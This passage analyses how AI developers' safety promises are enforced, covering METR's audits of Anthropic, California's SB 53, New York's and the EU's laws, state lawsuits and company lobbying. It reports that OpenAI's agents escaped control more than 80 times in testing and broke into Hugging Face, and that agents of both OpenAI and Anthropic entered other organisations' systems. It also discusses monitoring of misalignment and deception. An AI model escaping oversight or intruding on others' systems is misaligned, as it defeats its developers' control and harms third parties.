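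OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe it.

The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could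 monitor Astra.

Both sides could be largely right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company has promised to support, and managers can enforce the rule more strictly against people who cause them trouble. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have lost their jobs and can only infer OpenAI's motives. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying so little, but outsiders can't test an accusation it won't specify.

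A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the danger of Chinese espionage, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

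In the 2026 letter, the researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI continued its work with METR, signing agreements with it and three other outside assessors on 16 November. However, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment, and did not mention Altman's pledge. It also called them a first phase, so it may still keep his promise.

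### How staff can make a promise bind

Employees can raise a company's expected loss from breaking a promise. They notice breaches that outsiders would miss, and if they leave over one, the company has to replace people who are scarce and expensive.

A single resignation rarely hurts a company enough to change its behaviour. Leike was one of the best-known safety researchers in the world, and OpenAI broke up his team anyway. A threat to resign works better when many employees make it together and have other jobs to go to. OpenAI's staff made such a threat in November 2023, but they did so to bring back a chief executive, not to enforce a promise. The clearest success was on a smaller matter, the exit terms that Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI abandoned them within days of their becoming public, while it was trying to reassure its remaining staff.

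Leaving also has a drawback, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to leave, so fewer remain to complain. When half of OpenAI's safety staff left, the company lost many of those most likely to remind it of its promises. Leike and another senior researcher, John Schulman, went to Anthropic, where they could press for caution. That helps only if Anthropic listens, and it does nothing about the models OpenAI continues to build.

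Employees with most of their wealth in unsold shares also have a strong reason not to start a public fight with the company, while those who have been able to sell can afford to resign.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside inspectors have no career or shares in the company, and they can ask for records that an employee may never see. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports three times in 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low but criticized how Anthropic had reached or presented that conclusion.

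| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, in the February report | The report and some non-public material | A staff survey provided little evidence, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" |
| October | Misalignment, in the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
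| November | Automated research, in the August report | The internal version and extensive other data | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. METR agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model could not automate research in key fields. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response to the review.

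The August report argues that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment that remains. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A company that relies on its models' limited abilities to argue that risk is low will need a new argument once those abilities improve.

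Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight", because they saw only the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report still cannot see those examples.

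Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access. In September Amodei had promised evaluators access like an employee's, and a month later the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive it.

With deeper access, METR's evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic added in the private version of the report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

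The difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on its threshold for automated research, and one test for that threshold is a plausible doubling of the pace of progress. The private sentence sounds very close to that test, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, the public version left out the doubt that readers needed to judge how close the company was to the threshold.

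The public cannot check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also protect a commercial secret. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say which important evidence was missing.

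### How independent the inspectors are

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still does not meet the standard required of financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

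METR's reviews count somewhat against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, because they included published criticism that the company surely didn't welcome. METR has also worked with Anthropic's rivals. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies redacted little that affected its conclusions. But METR has never reported that Anthropic's current risk was high, so nobody knows whether the company would allow such a finding to be published or keep giving access to the people who wrote it. METR can only publish what its agreement allows, whereas the nuclear operators' inspectors could take their worst cases to a commission with the power to close a plant.

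Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, objects to relying on inspectors for a different reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could verify. An inspector's verdict on such a question is one more expert opinion, which other experts can't challenge without seeing the evidence. Promises about dates and amounts are much easier to audit. Someone with access to OpenAI's computing records in 2024 could have found out in an afternoon how much of the promised 20% Leike's team had received.

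## Laws, lawsuits and lobbying

METR can inspect only what Anthropic agrees to show it. A state can demand a company's records and punish it for breaking a promise, provided that the law makes the promise enforceable. Most promises to the public are not enforceable at first, because a contract requires each side to give something, and the public gave Google and OpenAI nothing in return for their pledges.

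A promise can still acquire legal force. Anthropic wrote its limits on military use into a contract with a customer. OpenAI made commitments to two attorneys general who could have sued it. Judges can rule that a false assurance deceived customers or investors. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then built SB 53 around an expert report that emphasised transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto.

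*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it sets its capability thresholds, protects its model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The law sets no capability thresholds and prescribes no safeguards, so how much a company must do depends on how much it promises.

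A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification. It seems a company could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change at the end of the month.

SB 53 sets a firmer deadline, requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new model. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have broken this rule, unless Google could use an exception for models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them. That exception would be hard to claim for a model offered in a free public app.

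Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the kinds of incident the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the state would probably have to rely on the one remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

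An analysis for the California Assembly shows how lawmakers narrowed the bill. They restricted several categories of incident to cases that cause actual harm and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also made companies' assessments of internal models confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

### The fine and the companies' revenue

California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to publish it. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, according to the California Legislature's summary. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), a legal blog, considers the maximum high and likely to encourage compliance.

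The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, or about $1 million every five minutes. Alphabet, with revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, takes in that much in less than 90 seconds. Even for the smallest company the law covers, the fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. It would be negligible to a developer that expected to gain $3 billion by breaking a promise.

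A court could find several violations at once, and an official finding that a company broke a promise might cost it far more in lost customers than the fine. SB 53 probably works mainly by raising the chance that a breach is detected, and much less by raising the penalty.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The version the legislature passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. The final law drops that prohibition and sets much lower fines.

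The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply, which includes writing and following a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still obey the Act.

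| Law | Dates | Main duty | Who reads the results | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The public; state officials for internal models | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
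| AI Act (European Union) | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Mainly the European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For Alphabet, 3% of revenue is about $12 billion, or 4,000 times New York's higher fine. The Commission can also demand improvements to a company's framework, test a model itself and restrict its sale in Europe. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that SB 53 makes companies' disclosures public, while the AI Act sends similar ones to regulators. Most Europeans will therefore never see these documents, whereas Californians can read a weak framework even though they cannot make the company improve it.

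### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

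OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this model could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled their meaning before the release, not in a report published with it. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

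Unclear wording in a company's framework may not be a defence under SB 53. The law excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not mention the separate duty to comply with the framework. OpenAI could therefore have been honest about its interpretation and still have broken the law. No court has ruled on whether unclear wording is a good defence. If it is, the law rewards companies for writing unclearly. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

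### Do such laws make promises vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules too weak to break. SB 53 works against this by listing the topics a framework has to cover, but a company can cover a topic without promising much. The law had been in force for five months when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described xAI's capability thresholds as effectively non-binding.

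OpenAI and Anthropic have also separated their commitments to the state from their other commitments. In a document dated 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Less than four months earlier, the Midas Project had used the Preparedness Framework against OpenAI. Anthropic had separated its commitments in a similar way in December 2025, before California's law took effect, and continued to call its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

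This arrangement may let a company make more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, since missing a goal there is less likely to bring a fine. It also leaves those promises outside the law's strongest provision. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it withdrew in February 2026, was probably not in a document that California could make it obey. SB 53 still prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, so it can apply to a voluntary promise.

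The evidence so far indicates that SB 53 has made companies publish more and at fixed times, and that the largest developers have been careful about which promises they bring under the law. It does not establish that the law made any promise vaguer. Testing that would require comparing the wording of frameworks before and after January 2026, both for companies the law covers and for companies it doesn't. Companies were already loosening their frameworks well before then for other reasons.

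### When a safety claim counts as a promise

American law punished companies for deceiving their customers long before SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can act against a claim that would mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decision, but not against puffery, a boast so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. "The most responsible AI company" is probably puffery, but "Two outside laboratories tested this model for six weeks" is a statement of fact, which they could challenge if it were false.

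Courts apply a similar distinction when investors sue. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna because the company's statements about integrity and compliance were too general for investors to rely on. Massey Energy had also said that it took its duties seriously, but it had published accident rates that investors said were false. They sued after an explosion in one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010, and the case settled for $265 million.

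A promise about the future is harder to challenge in court than a false figure. Breaking a promise is not usually fraud unless the company never meant to keep it or knew of facts that made it implausible. Suppose OpenAI sincerely intended in July 2023 to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, then changed its mind that autumn. A customer who sued would have to prove what the company's leaders were thinking in July and that the promise had affected the customer's decision to buy ChatGPT.

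The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares need to prove only that its prospectus was materially false or left out something important, not that the company meant to mislead them. Companies' usual legal protection for honest forecasts does not cover first share sales. A warning can also be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, an appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on that basis over a security flaw in its social network.

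Regulators can also replace a broken promise with a legally binding order. Facebook accepted one in 2012 to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The Federal Trade Commission obtained a $5 billion penalty in 2019 after Facebook violated the order. No AI developer is under a comparable order about catastrophic risk.

Here, too, companies face the most legal risk when they make definite statements. A lawyer who wanted to protect an AI developer would advise it to say that it cares deeply about safety and to omit specifics such as a number of weeks.

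### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other escapes by its agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its 1872 public nuisance law. A summary of the case in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) does not list a breach of SB 53 among the claims.

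Part of Bonta's case against OpenAI centres on the company's assurances. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were getting out. He also says OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A claim of constant oversight is much closer to a statement of fact than to puffery, so this part of the case looks fairly strong if OpenAI's words were as definite as Bonta describes.

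The suit's other claims do not depend on any promise. A company can create a public nuisance without having said anything about safety, and Bonta also argues that developing such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair. If he wins only on those claims, the case will show that the law can constrain a developer, but it will not show that the developer's promises constrained it.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI organisations that Bonta sued would owe $200,000. But California's courts have also counted misleading communications one by one, which led them to order Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million in a case about pelvic implants. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI fix its practices and surrender profits, which could cost it more than the penalties.

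*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Vinyas thinks that if Bonta is right, it is hard to believe that OpenAI made its public statements about transparency in good faith. The court should be able to settle the point by reading the subpoenas and OpenAI's replies.

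### Other suits, and Musk's

Other states have sued OpenAI mainly over harm to people who use ChatGPT. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026. Its complaint names Altman personally, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and makes ten claims, including fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states followed in October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their attorneys general argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, contrasted these harms with the company's claim that ChatGPT is safe. OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are ahead of those in many other products.

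Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing systems that they know they cannot control. The plaintiffs quote the companies' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of the risk and those in Anthropic's prospectus, more than their promises.

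If a court treats executives' candid warnings as proof that their company knew it was endangering people, other executives may stop giving them. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, a requirement for private plaintiffs under this law that California voters approved in 2004.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came closest to testing an AI company's founding promise, but it ended without a ruling on whether the company had broken that promise. Musk, who helped to fund OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, argued that it had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a profit-making business. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland decided in under two hours that he had sued too late. The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, according to *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal,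 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI won the case, but no court has decided that it kept its promise. The time limit for suing was three years. OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, and Musk sued in 2024. The outcome shows that someone who waits to see whether a company means to abandon its mission may lose the right to sue.

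### The European investigations

The European Commission may be next to test how far the law reaches. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got into other organisations' systems during tests, and the Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models.

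Some lawyers think that the AI Act, the law with the largest fines, does not cover such incidents because they happened before the models went on sale, when research and testing are exempt. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not apply once an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, because its actions are no longer confined to the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the code of practice, so officials can compare what the companies did with the frameworks they wrote to comply with the code.

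### Lobbying as a test of sincerity

Companies that ask for a coordinated slowdown say they cannot safely slow down while their rivals continue. If that is their real reason, they should welcome laws that also bind their rivals. Their record on four proposals is a partial test of this. The last proposal is federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption | Political spending |
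|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before it passed | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final law | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws; favours a national standard | About $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025; at least $20 million to a group that backs AI safeguards |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead; welcomed the law once signed | Welcomed the final law | Favours one national standard | About $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025; its president and his wife gave at least $25 million to a group that opposes strict state laws |
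| Google | Opposed | No endorsement; industry groups opposed it | No endorsement; industry groups opposed it | In favour | More than $10 million a year on federal lobbying |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it; called it a positive step once signed | No endorsement; industry groups opposed it | In favour | About $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025; at least $65 million to its own political groups |
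| Microsoft | No prominent position of its own | No prominent position of its own | No prominent position of its own | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban | About $10 million a year on federal lobbying |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Meta objected that a developer who releases a model for anyone to download cannot control what other people do with it, and that the threat of liability would end such releases. Google and Microsoft have argued that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow. These are reasonable objections to a state law, and a company could hold them while sincerely wanting a strict national one.

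The ten-year ban was a clearer test. It would have stopped the states from regulating AI but set no national safety rules, so a company that only wanted uniform rules had little reason to support it. Amodei publicly opposed it as "far too blunt an instrument". The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for it, although Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, criticised the idea. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

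Anthropic has the best record in this comparison, with some reservations. In 2024 it asked lawmakers to remove most of the state's power under SB 1047 to act before a catastrophe, even though a law about catastrophes would be most useful before one happens. It later endorsed SB 53 while other developers were resisting it, though the bill required little that Anthropic was not already doing. It also spent money on candidates who wanted more regulation of its own industry.

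OpenAI has repeatedly changed its position on regulation. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that a system of prior approval like Europe's would be "disastrous". By July 2026 OpenAI was praising California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which states prepare the way for a national standard. Nair, of the news site Forkast, reports that on 9 September the company endorsed four more Californian bills, one of which would require independent risk assessments.

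The change followed the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI badly needed political goodwill. The support may be sincere, but the timing makes it hard to know whether it will last. Much of the money also went to the opposing side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political group that raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave as a private citizen, and the group says it wants a single national framework, but its advertising gave New York voters no sign that OpenAI would soon welcome Bores's law.

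### Support for rules that hurt rivals more

A company can also support regulation for selfish reasons. Nair describes OpenAI's strategy as building a federal framework that favours the largest companies. Safeguards are expensive. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its new security standards had taken "substantial engineering work". A company with tens of billions of dollars can absorb such costs more easily than a newcomer.

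A desire to burden smaller competitors is a weak explanation for supporting SB 53, since most of its duties do not apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. It is a more plausible explanation for supporting compulsory audits, if small developers have to pay for them too. A weak national law that overrode stricter state laws would suit the large companies even better, because they could say they supported regulation while facing less of it. A company's support for "a federal standard" is therefore uninformative until it says what the standard would require.

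A company's willingness to let an outsider stop its product is more informative. Amodei has asked for an agency that could block unsafe models. OpenAI's federal blueprint would require government evaluation of the most capable models, but the evaluators would recommend safeguards and "not … approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Mowshowitz still thought the blueprint greatly exceeded expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported a broad AI bill in Congress, Barmann notes, but it had not passed by mid-November.

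### A standards body for the industry

The tests run by Hassabis's proposed standards body would eventually be legally binding. He based the proposal on FINRA, which works because American stockbrokers who deal with the public have to join it. It can fine them or expel them from the business. The AI industry already has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum shares research and safety practices but cannot keep a member's model off the market.

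Congress would have to grant that power, as well as protection from antitrust law if the body were to coordinate a slowdown. Without compulsory membership, the developer with the most to gain from racing could stay out. A body that depends on the industry for money and experts might also be slow to fail a large member's model. FINRA can expel one of its thousands of member firms with little effect on its budget, but a body for frontier AI would have perhaps half a dozen large members, and losing one could remove a sizeable share of its income.

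Google could show how serious the proposal is by asking Congress for those powers and accepting the tests for its own models in the meantime. It can share those models with outside testers before release without a new law or its rivals' agreement.
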